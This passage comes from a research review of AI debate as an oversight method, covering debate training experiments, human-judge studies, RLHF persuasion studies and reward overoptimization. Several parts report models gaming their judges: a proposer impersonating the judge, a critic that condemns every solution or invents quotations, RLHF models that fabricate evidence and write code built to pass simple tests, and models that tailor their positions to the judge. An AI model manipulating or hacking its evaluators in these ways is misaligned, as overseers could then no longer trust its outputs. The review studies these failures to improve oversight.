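The main comparison gives debate a 99.87% probability of having the higher peak accuracy. The calculation treats every solution as independent evidence, but several solutions to one problem tend to succeed or fail together. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the figure overconfident. In a hypothetical case with eight solutions per problem and a correlation of 0.5 between their outcomes, the effective sample size would be less than a quarter of the number of solutions, and the probability would fall to about 92%. Scoring both protocols on the same problems would offset some of this drop, since hard problems lower both scores.

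The 45% is less certain still, because it is the ratio of two small differences. Even if every solution were independent, the published intervals would allow a range of about 17% to 74%. The upper reference point also comes from a single run. If a second run on the answer key had peaked one percentage point lower, the gap recovered would have been 57%. If it had peaked one point higher, the gap recovered would have been 37%.

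The debate group also combines four runs with different setups. Three used different word limits and the fourth used a different critic prompt, while the three runs without a critic differed only in their random seeds. Kenton and colleagues checked that the debate runs behaved similarly and varied about as much as the seeds did, so pooling them is reasonable and suggests that the result doesn't depend on one exact word limit. But with only four debate runs and three runs without a critic, it is hard to judge how often a repeat would show the same two-point advantage.

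Comparing runs at their highest measured accuracy may also favor debate slightly. Measured accuracy fluctuates by chance, so the highest of many similar measurements tends to overstate the true accuracy. A debate run stays near its peak for a long time, which gives it more chances at an overly high measurement than a run that peaks briefly and declines.

None of this casts much doubt on the more important finding, that the curves have different shapes, but the difference in learning rate might. Kenton and colleagues trained debate at a quarter of the rate they used without a critic, to keep the two players stable, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. Slower training could itself delay hacking. Without a critic, the proposer was impersonating the judge in 90% of its solutions after 30% of training. At a quarter of the speed, it would reach that level only after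 120% of training, past the end of a run of the same length. The paper describes no run without a critic at the lower rate, so it does not control for this.

Two results suggest that the critic does more than slow training down. Accuracy reached a higher peak with the critic, whereas slower training alone should only delay the same peak. Debate's accuracy also leveled off at around 40% of training, and matches between neighboring checkpoints suggested that both players had stopped improving by then. But a lower learning rate can also raise a peak by making training less erratic, and matches between checkpoints only 5% of training apart could miss a slow drift towards hacking.

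The comparison between a critique alone and a critique with rebuttal is less exposed to this problem if both used the reduced rate. The version with a rebuttal may still have changed its solutions more slowly, because it has three turns to train and only about a third of the examples train the proposer's solution.

Several alternatives failed. Asking the judge to pick the better of two solutions led to faster hacking than having it judge each one separately. Making the proposer write short numbered steps lowered the peak and sped up the decline. Debates that allowed draws, and debates with a critic that did not learn, did no better than having no critic. The paper does not give the learning rates for those debates, but if they also used the lower rate, slow training alone cannot have protected the proposer.

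Kenton and colleagues take the frozen critic's failure as a sign that proposer and critic must train together. Arcadia Alignment's selection experiments seemed to suggest otherwise, but they averaged over many critiques of each solution, and this training did not. The frozen-critic runs were also preliminary, so the two results may not conflict.

### When accuracy rises and the judge gets worse

Another team ran a similar experiment with open models at the same time, and Kenton and colleagues discuss it as a close comparison. Qwen3-30B-A3B was both proposer and critic on the harder questions of MATH, a standard set of competition problems. The main judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. Over about 100 training steps, the proposer became more accurate under every protocol. It was more accurate when trained with a critic than without one, and most accurate when rewarded using the answer key.

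The critic, meanwhile, learned to condemn every solution, using strong, emotional language to call correct work incomplete or inadequate. In four-turn debates, it learned to call the solution correct in its first critique and then denounce it in its closing statement, when the proposer could no longer reply. After the first 50 steps of the four-turn run, the judge's accuracy fell sharply, mostly because it was rejecting correct solutions. When Qwen itself judged, accuracy fell more slowly, although its verdicts had been nearly perfect at the start.

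A proposer can improve even when the judge has become this unreliable, because training depends on whether correct solutions receive more reward than wrong ones. A critic can lower both rewards without making them equal. The following example uses invented numbers and assumes that 80% of solutions are correct.

| | Before the critic learns to condemn everything | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted | 95% | 40% |
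| Wrong solutions accepted | 65% | 10% |
| Advantage of a correct solution | 30 points | 30 points |
| Judge accuracy | 83% | 50% |
| MCC | 0.38 | 0.25 |

The judge's accuracy falls by 33 points, but on average the proposer still gains as much from being right. This would explain why the proposer stayed accurate both here and in the experiment with the lying critic and the weakened Gemini judge. The proposer loses this incentive if the critic becomes so effective that the judge rejects everything, as happened in the Gemini experiments without a word limit.

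So a falling judge score does not always mean that the proposer is getting worse. The critic may instead be getting better at fooling the judge, which makes the proposer's task harder but may still lead it to write better solutions. When the proposer fools the judge, wrong solutions are rewarded, which directly weakens the incentive to be correct. For a developer who plans to keep only the solutions, hacking by the critic is therefore less harmful than hacking by the proposer, but it is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use the verdicts or critiques. Since one set of weights plays both roles, the model that writes the solutions has also had extensive practice in making false accusations.

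Kenton and colleagues emphasize that the two experiments differed in difficulty. Qwen could already solve most of the MATH problems, and a capable judge also found them too easy to judge. They believe this is why the other team weakened the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. Their own proposer had room to improve and could reason at greater length. This difference could well affect the critic. When most solutions are correct, the critic has few real errors to find and more to gain from bluffing, and if its reasoning is kept short, it will miss some of the errors that do exist.

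The length allowed for visible criticism may matter just as much. Each turn in the Qwen experiment could run to 768 tokens, about 500 to 600 words, which is several times the limit for the Gemini critic. Without a limit, the Gemini critic dominated too. The critic also spoke last in every Qwen debate, whereas the proposer spoke last in the Gemini debates with a rebuttal. On this reading, an unrestricted critic learns the same thing in both experiments, and the experiments differ mainly in whether the researchers restricted it.

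The Qwen result is also more tentative, because it comes from one random seed and the team had spent more effort on the prompts for debate than on those for the proposer alone. The advantage of having a critic appeared only with the weak judge, as the protocols produced similar accuracy with the stronger one.

### Prover–estimator training

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models on QuALITY questions with the prover–estimator protocol, the variant of debate meant to stop a debater from hiding an error among many sub-claims.

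A debate begins with the claim that a particular answer is correct. A model called the prover breaks the claim into smaller ones, and another model, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a sub-claim, ideally one where the estimator's probability is badly wrong, and breaks it down further. When the debate reaches a claim simple enough to check, an outside model rules on it. The design is meant to prevent a dishonest prover from choosing where to hide its error before the estimator has assigned a probability to it.

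Guan and Hou used two copies of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, one as the prover and one as the estimator. They trained the estimator after every round of debates to reduce its Brier score, (y − p)², where p is the probability it assigned to a claim and y is 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false. They trained the prover by reinforcement learning after every fifth round, rewarding it more when it exposed a poor estimate and when its breakdown led to a correct final answer. GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 made the rulings by majority vote over repeated checks.

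Neither model learned much. The estimator's Brier score fluctuated without clear improvement, and its accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's sub-claims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 even though it could read the story. Always answering 0.5 would produce a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the claims were true.

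Guan and Hou interpret this as a mismatch between incentives and optimization, since a game can have an honest equilibrium that training never reaches. The general point is sound, but their experiment only weakly supports it. The prover's divergence from its starting model, which measures how much its behavior changed, stayed almost flat. With at most 100 rounds and an update every fifth round, the prover received no more than 20 updates. Because it hardly changed, it did not converge on any strategy, including the "degenerate strategies" that the paper's abstract describes.

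The models that check the final claims are also far stronger than the debaters, the reverse of the usual setup. Guan and Hou report no final-answer accuracy on new questions, so their results cannot show whether a more persuasive prover would have been more truthful. They list small models, shallow debates and noisy rulings among the limitations. They propose establishing that the rulings are reliable, then training the estimator alone until its probabilities are accurate, and only then letting the prover learn against it.

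## Evidence from human judges

In every training experiment described so far, the judge was a language model. Human judges get tired, skim and bring their own opinions, and a debater trained to persuade a model might not know how to persuade a person. There seems to be no direct test of trained debaters with human judges, so the evidence comes from people who judged untrained debaters and from people who faced AI persuaders that had no opponent.

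### People judging the story debates

Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people through an annotation platform and kept 21 after a trial, choosing those who tended to agree with the other judges and explained their verdicts well. They did not select for accuracy, because a developer without an answer key couldn't do so. The judges then worked through several practice batches over five weeks, so they had far more experience than an ordinary user who rates a chatbot's answers.

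In the main test, human judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. The debaters and consultants were GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 selection. The judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. In a separate test on 24 questions, people who saw no arguments scored 60%. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference to accuracy. Human judges were more accurate than GPT-4-Turbo judges, by 12 percentage points in debate and 24 in consultancy.

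After debates, human judges were right more often than their stated confidence implied, while GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident on the same transcripts. The human judges' confidence was also better calibrated in debate than in consultancy. A developer could use stated confidence to decide which verdicts to discard. In debates where the judge asked no questions, 65% of verdicts had at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those were right. If overall accuracy was 88%, the remaining verdicts were right about 77% of the time. Combining the votes of six judges raised accuracy in debate to up to 98%.

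The team then read the transcripts behind all 161 wrong verdicts and noted every error that contributed. In 67% of the wrongly judged debates, the debater with the true answer used its evidence badly, usually by missing a decisive quotation or repeating an old one. That debater failed to answer its opponent properly in 26%, and the judge misread or overlooked something in 25%. In 74% of the wrong consultancy verdicts, the judge couldn't get the consultant to reveal the evidence against its own answer.

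Khan and colleagues conclude that the debaters, rather than the judges, limit accuracy. If so, better debaters should make human judges more accurate, provided that the side arguing for the true answer improves more than the other. But the researchers already knew the right answer, which makes a missed quotation look more decisive, so they may have blamed the debaters too much. Their analysis also covers only wrong verdicts, so it can't show how often people were right for a bad reason.

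### Weaker debaters in front of people

Khan and colleagues varied the strength of the debaters for human judges in a smaller experiment with 32 questions and 519 verdicts. They used two weaker debaters, Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 and GPT-3.5 with best-of-16, which had ratings of 79 and −60 from model judges, compared with 141 for GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16. People were less accurate with either of the weaker debaters than in any of the team's experiments with GPT-4 debaters, where accuracy in debates without judge questions ranged from 86% to 92%. This is consistent with the trend found with model judges.

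Human judges' accuracy was very similar for the two weaker debaters, even though model judges' ratings put them 139 points apart. Only 62 points separated the better of the two from GPT-4-Turbo. Khan and colleagues infer that people and models differ in what persuades them. A rating from model judges may therefore be a poor guide to how persuasive a debater is to people.

Like the tournament with model judges, this comparison mostly varies which model debates. The practice experiments come a little closer to isolating persuasion, because they all used GPT-4 models with different amounts of selection. They show no obvious benefit from heavier selection. Judges were 88% accurate with best-of-16 in the main test, and 92% accurate in at least one experiment with lighter selection. But the questions, prompts and word limits also changed between experiments, which could easily hide a modest effect.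 The study gives some support for the correlation across different models when people judge, but it doesn't test whether training one model to be more persuasive would make people more accurate.

### Judges who begin with a false belief

Carro and colleagues studied debates on subjects where a judge may already believe something false, which is unlikely with an obscure science-fiction story. For each of ten scientific and technological developments, they wrote ten pairs of specific statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters without training for the task, and each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

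The researchers first sorted participants by their general belief about a topic, so that about half began with a correct belief and half with a false one. For example, someone who thinks that supersonic aircraft never existed will probably also think that US policy in the 1970s concerned only exploratory research, when in fact it restricted an existing market. Each person then chose between two specific statements, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read the debate and chose again.

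Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = .028). In consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance. In another condition, people read a debate on one statement and then answered a question about a related one. Their accuracy was 58.4%, which suggests the correction might carry over, but this was not significantly better than guessing.

The 16-point gain probably overstates the effect. The percentages are consistent with 38 of 92 people being right before the debate and 53 afterwards. The other groups began close to 50%, so this one seems to have started unusually low. If some of its members were guessing, their second guesses would have raised the score even without a debate. Two other groups also read debates before discussing them with other judges. They began at 52% and 50% and rose by 11 and 4 points, but neither change was significant after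 correction for multiple tests. The average gain across all three groups is about ten points.

The results for language models were mixed. The table shows the accuracy of judges given no instructions about what to believe, alongside the human result.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Statistically significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
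| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Apart from Gemma, these models still ended well above the human judges. They probably knew many of the facts from their training data, so debate had little to add. Carro and colleagues also told some model judges to hold a mistaken general view, to imitate false beliefs. Debate raised these judges' accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but lowered it from 13.1% to 8.1% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers acknowledge that these results may partly reflect how a model handles conflicting instructions, since they told it both to argue from the assigned view and to abandon that view if the evidence was strong enough.

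People don't always judge debates more accurately than models. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges reached 70.1% accuracy after debates on disputed factual claims, and GPT-4o reached 69.8%. Models told to adopt a human persona reached 78.5% when the debaters knew the persona. So accuracy measured with model judges can overestimate or underestimate human accuracy, depending on the task and how much the models already know.

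### Training for approval without an opponent

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied how training models for approval can affect people when no opponent argues back. They trained small language models on two tasks. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 chose between two answers to a QuALITY question and argued for its choice. In the second, a model of the same size wrote programs. Unlike a consultant, these models were free to give the correct answer.

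During training, an automatic reward replaced human judges, as is usual in RLHF. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on human verdicts collected by Khan and colleagues and the other on the preferences of people comparing chatbots on the website Chatbot Arena. For programming, a solution earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

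People then judged the model's outputs from before and after training, on 250 questions per task. The 35 readers could see the story but had only three minutes, far too little time to read all of it. The ten programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. The table's last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong human verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
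|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on story questions | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' own accuracy hardly changed, so people approved more often without getting better answers. In the first row, they were wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because the readers used their full three minutes in both cases and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded correct answers directly, the models became more accurate and their remaining errors misled people far less often. The problem therefore seems to be rewarding approval rather than reinforcement learning itself.

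After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence, and its arguments for wrong answers had fewer internal contradictions. The programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to inspect but passed the simple tests people tried. Readers also accepted more wrong answers with complete confidence. This weakens the case for relying on confident verdicts, which worked well in Khan and colleagues' debates but might not work against a model trained for approval.

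The models in the study had no contact with people during training, but what they learned from the reward still worked on people. This happened even with the general reward model, which was not trained on verdicts about the stories. A debater trained against a model judge could also learn tricks that work on people.

Wen and colleagues trained no critic, so their study doesn't measure how much an opponent would have helped. Their judges had a story and a time limit, while judges in the hidden-text debates had only the transcript. Earlier training of consultants against a model judge left accuracy flat, so a lone speaker doesn't always make judges less accurate. The contrast with debate suggests that an opponent helps, but the studies also differ in other ways.

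### Persuasion on political questions

Some studies have tested much stronger models as persuaders in conversations about politics. They measure how much a conversation changes a person's agreement with a statement, on a scale from 0 to 100, and separately check the facts the model cites. They can't measure judge accuracy, because whether a policy is a good idea has no established correct answer.

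*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people in the UK. In one method, which closely resembles best-of-N selection, the persuader wrote at least 12 replies at each turn and a reward model picked one. The researchers had trained the reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change a person's opinion.

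With Llama models, this selection increased the shift in opinion by 2.32 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. Both effects are small, but accuracy moved in the opposite direction from what Khan and colleagues found in debate. The differences were larger between two versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained differently. The newer version shifted opinions by 3.5 points more, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. Imitating persuasive conversations, by contrast, made claims more accurate without significantly increasing persuasion.

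False claims don't seem to have been more persuasive in themselves. When the researchers told a model to invent information, it made more inaccurate claims but persuaded people no better. Models were most persuasive when told to supply plenty of facts and evidence, but the strongest persuaders among them became less accurate under this instruction. The newer GPT-4o then made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of making more claims with nobody to challenge the bad ones.

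The same group then compared AI with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which analyzed 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who had time to prepare and could win cash prizes. The debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points relative to a neutral chat, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. Most of the AI's effect faded, with 1.9 points remaining five to ten months later.

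The AI's advantage came mainly from how much it said. When the researchers limited it to messages of about human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than coached debaters. Word limits remove much of this advantage, which may be why Kenton and colleagues' critic needed a word limit.

Listeners were poor at noticing false claims. Across conversations, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally associated with changes of opinion. These results are the strongest evidence here that persuasiveness needn't track truth when people hear only one side. Because each listener had only one conversation partner, they don't show that people would miss the same errors if an opponent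 pointed them out.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have had people judge debates between models trained to several levels of persuasiveness. Arnesen and colleagues trained their judge model on human verdicts, but people never judged their trained debaters.

Cost may be one reason. If training raised human judges' accuracy from 88% to 92%, a study would need roughly 880 independent verdicts at each level of training to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level. Arnesen and colleagues found a gain of the same size, four points, with a model judge. Khan and colleagues' main test collected 953 verdicts across all its protocols, and these were not independent because the same 21 people judged the same 47 questions.

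## What a positive correlation says about remaining manipulation

Even if people became more accurate when judging trained debaters, we would not know how the debaters had produced the gain. Accuracy can rise while residual manipulation stays the same or grows. Residual manipulation is the influence that remains after training from features that would help a false claim just as much.

### From a rise in accuracy to a claim about manipulation

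An optimistic reading of the training results goes like this:

1. Training made debaters more persuasive.
2. Judges became more accurate when the trained model debated a copy of itself.
3. A skill that helps both sides equally cancels out between copies, so the true side must have gained more than the false side.
4. Training therefore taught the debaters to argue in ways that depend on the truth.
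5. So less manipulation remains than before.

The New York University experiment supports this reasoning up to the step where the true side gains more. But that larger gain is an average over several hundred questions and everything the model learned, and the last two steps only follow if it holds for each thing the model learned.

Arnesen and colleagues argue that if a rhetorical trick, such as repetition or baseless claims, is equally persuasive for true and false answers, rewarding it should not make judges more accurate. Accuracy did go up, so the debaters must have learned something besides such tricks. But they may still have learned the tricks too. A model that gets better at finding quotations and also starts to sound more certain can produce the same four-point gain as one that only gets better at finding quotations.

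In one published debate between two copies of the fully trained model, both debaters stretch their evidence in much the same way, although one of them has the true answer. They disagree about why a family in a story is travelling together. One argues that the family are missionaries who want to colonize planets, and calls a character's line, "We can have all the babies we want", a hallmark of missionary colonization. The other argues that the family hope to make money, and cites the grandfather's complaint about their vehicle, "It's these '23 models", as evidence. Each also claims that the story never mentions a motive of the kind its opponent proposes, which the judge cannot check. A single transcript can't show how common such stretching is.

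The reinforcement learning experiments provide a clearer counterexample. With a weakened judge, the critic invented quotations, which the judge often accepted, yet the proposer's solutions still became more accurate. Kenton and colleagues say they do not fully understand which kinds of judge hacking debate prevents, or how these show up in individual solutions. They list reducing persuasion and deception as a future goal, separate from the judge scores they measured.

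### Verdicts that change in both directions

Suppose a judge rules once on each of 433 questions, the number in the New York University test. It gets 325 right with the untrained debaters and 342 right with the trained ones, so its accuracy rises from 75% to 79%. Training may simply have corrected 17 verdicts and changed no others, but it could also have corrected 60 and spoiled 43, for the same net gain. In the second case, the trained debaters misled the judge on 13% of the questions it got right with the untrained ones.

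To tell these cases apart, researchers need only one more number. Let G be the net gain in right verdicts and D the number of questions on which the verdict changed. Then

corrected verdicts = (D + G) / 2

spoiled verdicts = (D − G) / 2

If D is 17, there are 17 corrected verdicts and no spoiled ones. If D is 103, there are 60 corrected verdicts and 43 spoiled ones. Accuracy is the same in both cases, but the two sets of verdicts agree on 96% of questions in the first case and 76% in the second.

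A spoiled verdict is not always a sign of manipulation, because debaters write different speeches each time and some verdicts would change even without training. Suppose the judge is always right on 260 of the questions and has a 37.5% chance of being right on each of the other 173. Its expected accuracy is 75%. If the same untrained model debates every question twice, about 40 right verdicts will turn wrong and about 40 wrong ones will turn right. So 43 spoiled verdicts after training might be due to chance. Researchers would have to run the untrained model twice to find out how many changes to expect, or run several debates on each question and compare the share of right verdicts before and after training.

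*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* includes a paired comparison like this, although it compares debate formats rather than stages of training. For three sets of models, verdicts after a full debate matched verdicts after the opening arguments alone on 99.2%, 94.1% and 96.3% of questions. Rebuttals can therefore have turned at most 5.9% of verdicts from right to wrong in any set. The same analysis found that a proposer's explanation helped judges recognize correct solutions to grid puzzles but also made them more likely to accept wrong ones. Averaging these two effects could make the explanation look almost irrelevant.

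The 2026 study by Carro and colleagues also tracked the direction of change, counting both the judges whom debate corrected and those whom it misled. In addition, the study had groups of model judges discuss their answers. In groups of similar judges, minorities with the right answer gave it up more often than minorities with the wrong answer came to accept the right one, even when the correct minority had been more confident. The pattern reversed in diverse groups. Because the judges were persuading one another, this result is weak evidence about debaters, but it shows that being right does not always make a position more persuasive.

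Counting wrong verdicts misses cases where the judge reaches the right answer for a bad reason. The count can also include errors the judge had good reason to make, such as when the debater on the false side finds a passage that supports its answer. Identifying either kind of case requires reading the transcripts.

### Rhetoric that favors neither side

Rhetoric that makes both sides more persuasive by the same amount in every debate cancels out. But if one copy of the model happens to write a more confident speech or a better slogan, rhetoric can help the true side in some debates and the false side in others. This lowers accuracy even if the average benefit to each side is the same.

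A simple model shows why. Let M be how strongly the judge leans towards the true side in a particular debate:

M = T + e + X·r

T is the true side's average lead, which comes from having better evidence. The term e is the variation in that lead from one debate to another, and r is the luck of the rhetoric. Both are independent, normally distributed random numbers with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. X sets how much the rhetoric matters. The judge is right when M is above zero. Because e + X·r has a variance of 1 + X²,

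accuracy = Φ( T / √(1 + X²) )

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal random number is below z. The values of T and X below are invented.

| True side's lead (T) | Spread from rhetoric (X) | Judge accuracy | Accuracy without the rhetoric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 0.7 | 1 | 69% | 76% |
| 0.7 | 2 | 62% | 76% |
| 1.4 | 1 | 84% | 92% |

Rhetoric lowers accuracy here because the judge would have been right in most debates without it, so there are more right verdicts to reverse than wrong ones. In the last row, rhetoric changes about 11 of every 100 verdicts from right to wrong and about 3 from wrong to right.

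Suppose that training moves a debater from the first row to the last. Accuracy rises from 76% to 84%, but the share of verdicts decided by rhetoric also rises, from zero to more than one in ten. Because the true side's lead has doubled, this damage doesn't show up in the accuracy figure, and the debater looks like a success.

A smaller gain in accuracy is just as ambiguous, because different changes in T and X can produce it. Without any rhetoric, accuracy rises from 75% to 79% if T rises from 0.67 to 0.81. It rises by the same amount if T goes from 0.67 to 1.14 while X goes from 0 to 1, though the judge would have reached 87% without the rhetoric. Accuracy can also rise without any change in T. If T stays at 0.7 and X falls from 1 to 0, accuracy rises from 69% to 76% only because there is less manipulation.

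The model is crude because it assumes that rhetoric is unrelated to the evidence. A debater with a weak case may rely on rhetoric more, which would also reduce T. The model does show, though, that if both copies use the same trick to the same effect in every debate, X can be close to zero even though both speeches use the trick heavily. The trick would then not affect judge accuracy in debates between copies, but it would have its full effect on someone who read only one of the speeches.

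### Separate ratings and new judges

Rating the debater separately on the true and false sides can show changes that an average hides. In the invented example from earlier, training adds 200 points on the true side and 100 on the false side, and predicted accuracy in debates between copies rises from 64% to 76%. But if the trained model defends the false answer against the untrained model, their ratings are equal and predicted accuracy drops to 50%. Training has made debates between copies more accurate, but it has also made the model better at arguing for false answers.

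Researchers could run that match directly. Arnesen and colleagues' published ratings can't replace it, because each of their matches combines a debate on one side with a debate on the other. Even separate ratings for each side would not isolate manipulation, because the false side may have gained by finding real passages that support a tempting wrong answer, and part of the true side's gain may be rhetoric.

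Testing debaters with a new judge can reveal tricks that work only on the judge used in training. The New York University debaters kept almost the same ranking under a new judge, but this test would not detect manipulation that works on both judges.

Language models seem to share some weaknesses. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues tested model judges on a dataset of 27,756 persuasive arguments about subjective, harmful and false claims. Even when told to judge only the rhetoric, the judges scored a bare assertion that matched the views they had acquired in training higher than a well-made argument against it. Two judges with similar training could therefore agree on a winner because both already held the winner's view. This matters less for obscure science-fiction stories, about which a model is unlikely to have views, than for questions of fact or policy.

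### When persuasive arguments get lower ratings

A separate model can also rate the quality of the arguments. If a debater wins with poor ones, it may be manipulating the judge. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) found that more persuasive arguments can be rated lower in quality.

They reasoned that defending a false answer is lying only if the debater believes the answer is false, so they used questions without a correct answer, mostly moral dilemmas. One question is whether a scientist should continue a project that the military is likely to use for mass destruction. They asked four models for their views on 300 such questions, with repeats and rewordings, and kept the 145 on which every model was consistent. None of the models had been trained to debate.

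Each pair of models debated every question from both sides, and each debater had three turns of about 200 words. The judge was Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model. When the debaters wrote simultaneously, OpenAI's o3 had an Elo rating of 110.7, Claude Sonnet 4 had 12.9, GPT-4o had −35.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash had −88.3. The researchers also fitted two ratings for each model, one for defending its own view and one for arguing against it. All four models were more persuasive when they defended their own view.

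GPT-5-chat then compared pairs of arguments that a model had written on the same question, one for the model's own view and one against it, without knowing which was which. It preferred the arguments against the model's view on relevance, clarity and use of evidence (p < 0.0001 for each). It picked the argument against the model's view as the less attacking one 46.38% of the time (p = 0.0027), so those arguments were slightly more aggressive. The models won more often when they argued for their own view, although those arguments got lower ratings on relevance, clarity and use of evidence.

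The difference in quality may be small. The design implies 1,740 comparisons on each criterion (three for every question and model). With that many comparisons, a preference of about 55% is enough for a p-value below 0.0001.

Shared views could also explain the persuasion result. The debaters seem to have agreed on many questions. For example, they consistently put obeying the law above keeping a promise when the two conflicted. The judge may have shared these views, since it gave the same answer in 84.5% of the simultaneous debates on a given question, whichever models were arguing. If so, a model defending its own view was usually defending the answer the judge already preferred.

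The quality ratings are harder to explain this way. If GPT-5-chat had the same views and the bias that Zahraei and colleagues describe, it should have preferred the arguments for those views, but it did the opposite. However, the two measures come from different models, one reading whole debates and the other single arguments, so some of the contradiction may be disagreement between the judges. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes more effort and leads to more elaborate stories, but they are unsure whether this applies to AI. Unpopular positions may simply need more explanation.

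A low quality rating doesn't reliably indicate manipulation. A debater can win with mediocre arguments because the judge already agrees with its position, and an argument can get a high rating even if its author would reject it.

The same study found an advantage that favors neither answer. In some debates, the models took turns, so the second debater could read the first one's argument before writing its own. The second debater won far more often than chance in five of the six pairings. If each answer's debater goes second equally often, neither answer gains on average, but some verdicts still depend on who went second.

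The models also adapted their position to their audience. Before the debates in which they took turns, one model read a description of a judge likely to disagree with its view, then chose which answer to defend. All four models often switched to the answer the judge would prefer, but rarely did so without the description. Experiments that assign debaters their answers, as the reading studies did, can't detect this kind of manipulation.

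### Rewriting the debates in a uniform style

A more direct test would remove the style from finished debates and see what happens to the verdicts:

1. Collect debates from before and after training.
2. Have another model rewrite every speech to the same length and in the same plain tone, keeping all the claims and quotations. This model should not see the story or know which answer is true.
3. Have the judge rule on the original and rewritten versions, with the answers in both orders.
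4. Count the corrected and spoiled verdicts for each stage of training.

If rhetoric adds random variation, accuracy should rise after the rewrite. In the example with T = 1.4 and X = 1, removing all of that variation would raise accuracy from 84% to 92%. Researchers could also rewrite the matches between the trained model and its earlier self. The trained model won 82.5% of those in the New York University experiment. If it won only 60% after the rewrite, much of what it had learned would be style.

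No published study appears to have applied this test to trained debaters. Arnesen and colleagues gave their debaters' speeches to a second judge but kept the original wording.

The test would detect padding, repetition, bold type and an authoritative tone. Rewriting would remove the capital letters from the Gemini critic's accusations, for example, but keep the accusations and the quotations the critic had invented. In the story debates, it would keep the shortened quotation about Gorb's cleverness and the claim that a complaint about a vehicle reveals a commercial motive. In these cases, a debater manipulates the judge by choosing and framing its evidence, and a faithful rewrite has to preserve that choice and framing. If the verdicts stayed the same, we could conclude that style had little net effect, but not that the debaters were arguing honestly.

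A fall in accuracy would also be hard to interpret, because the rewriting model might cut an explanation the judge needed, make a bad argument more coherent, or remove hesitation that gave away a weak case. To measure these side effects, researchers could rewrite the untrained model's speeches in the same way and have people check that a sample of the rewritten speeches still makes the same claims.

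Researchers can judge old debates again with little extra work if they plan for it. Khan and colleagues kept answer labels and opponents' names out of their debaters' prompts, so they could swap the order of the arguments without running new debates. When people could question the debaters, those names and labels did appear, so the team had to run each debate twice.

A stricter test would remove the arguments and leave the judge only the quotations, which would also remove most of the framing that a change of style leaves in place. Researchers could run this test on debates from before and after training, showing the judge a few sentences on either side of each quotation. The judge would then see Corrigan's missing half-sentence, but not a decisive passage elsewhere in the story that neither debater had quoted, so someone who has read the story would still have to check what the debaters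 left out.

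## How the relation could fail as debaters grow stronger

All of these tests cover existing debaters, but a developer also needs to know about the next one, which may train for longer or start from a better model. Persuasiveness and accuracy can rise together for a while and then diverge, as they did for the mathematics proposer that Kenton and colleagues trained without a critic.

### Too much optimization against one judge

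Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this kind of separation in training on human feedback. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they wanted, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They labeled pairs of answers with the gold model, trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels, and then optimized a language model against the proxies. The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell.

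The curve depends on how far the optimized model has moved from the original. Gao and colleagues measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each output of the new model, take the logarithm of how many times likelier the new model is to write it than the original was, then average over outputs. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gold score R is

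best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

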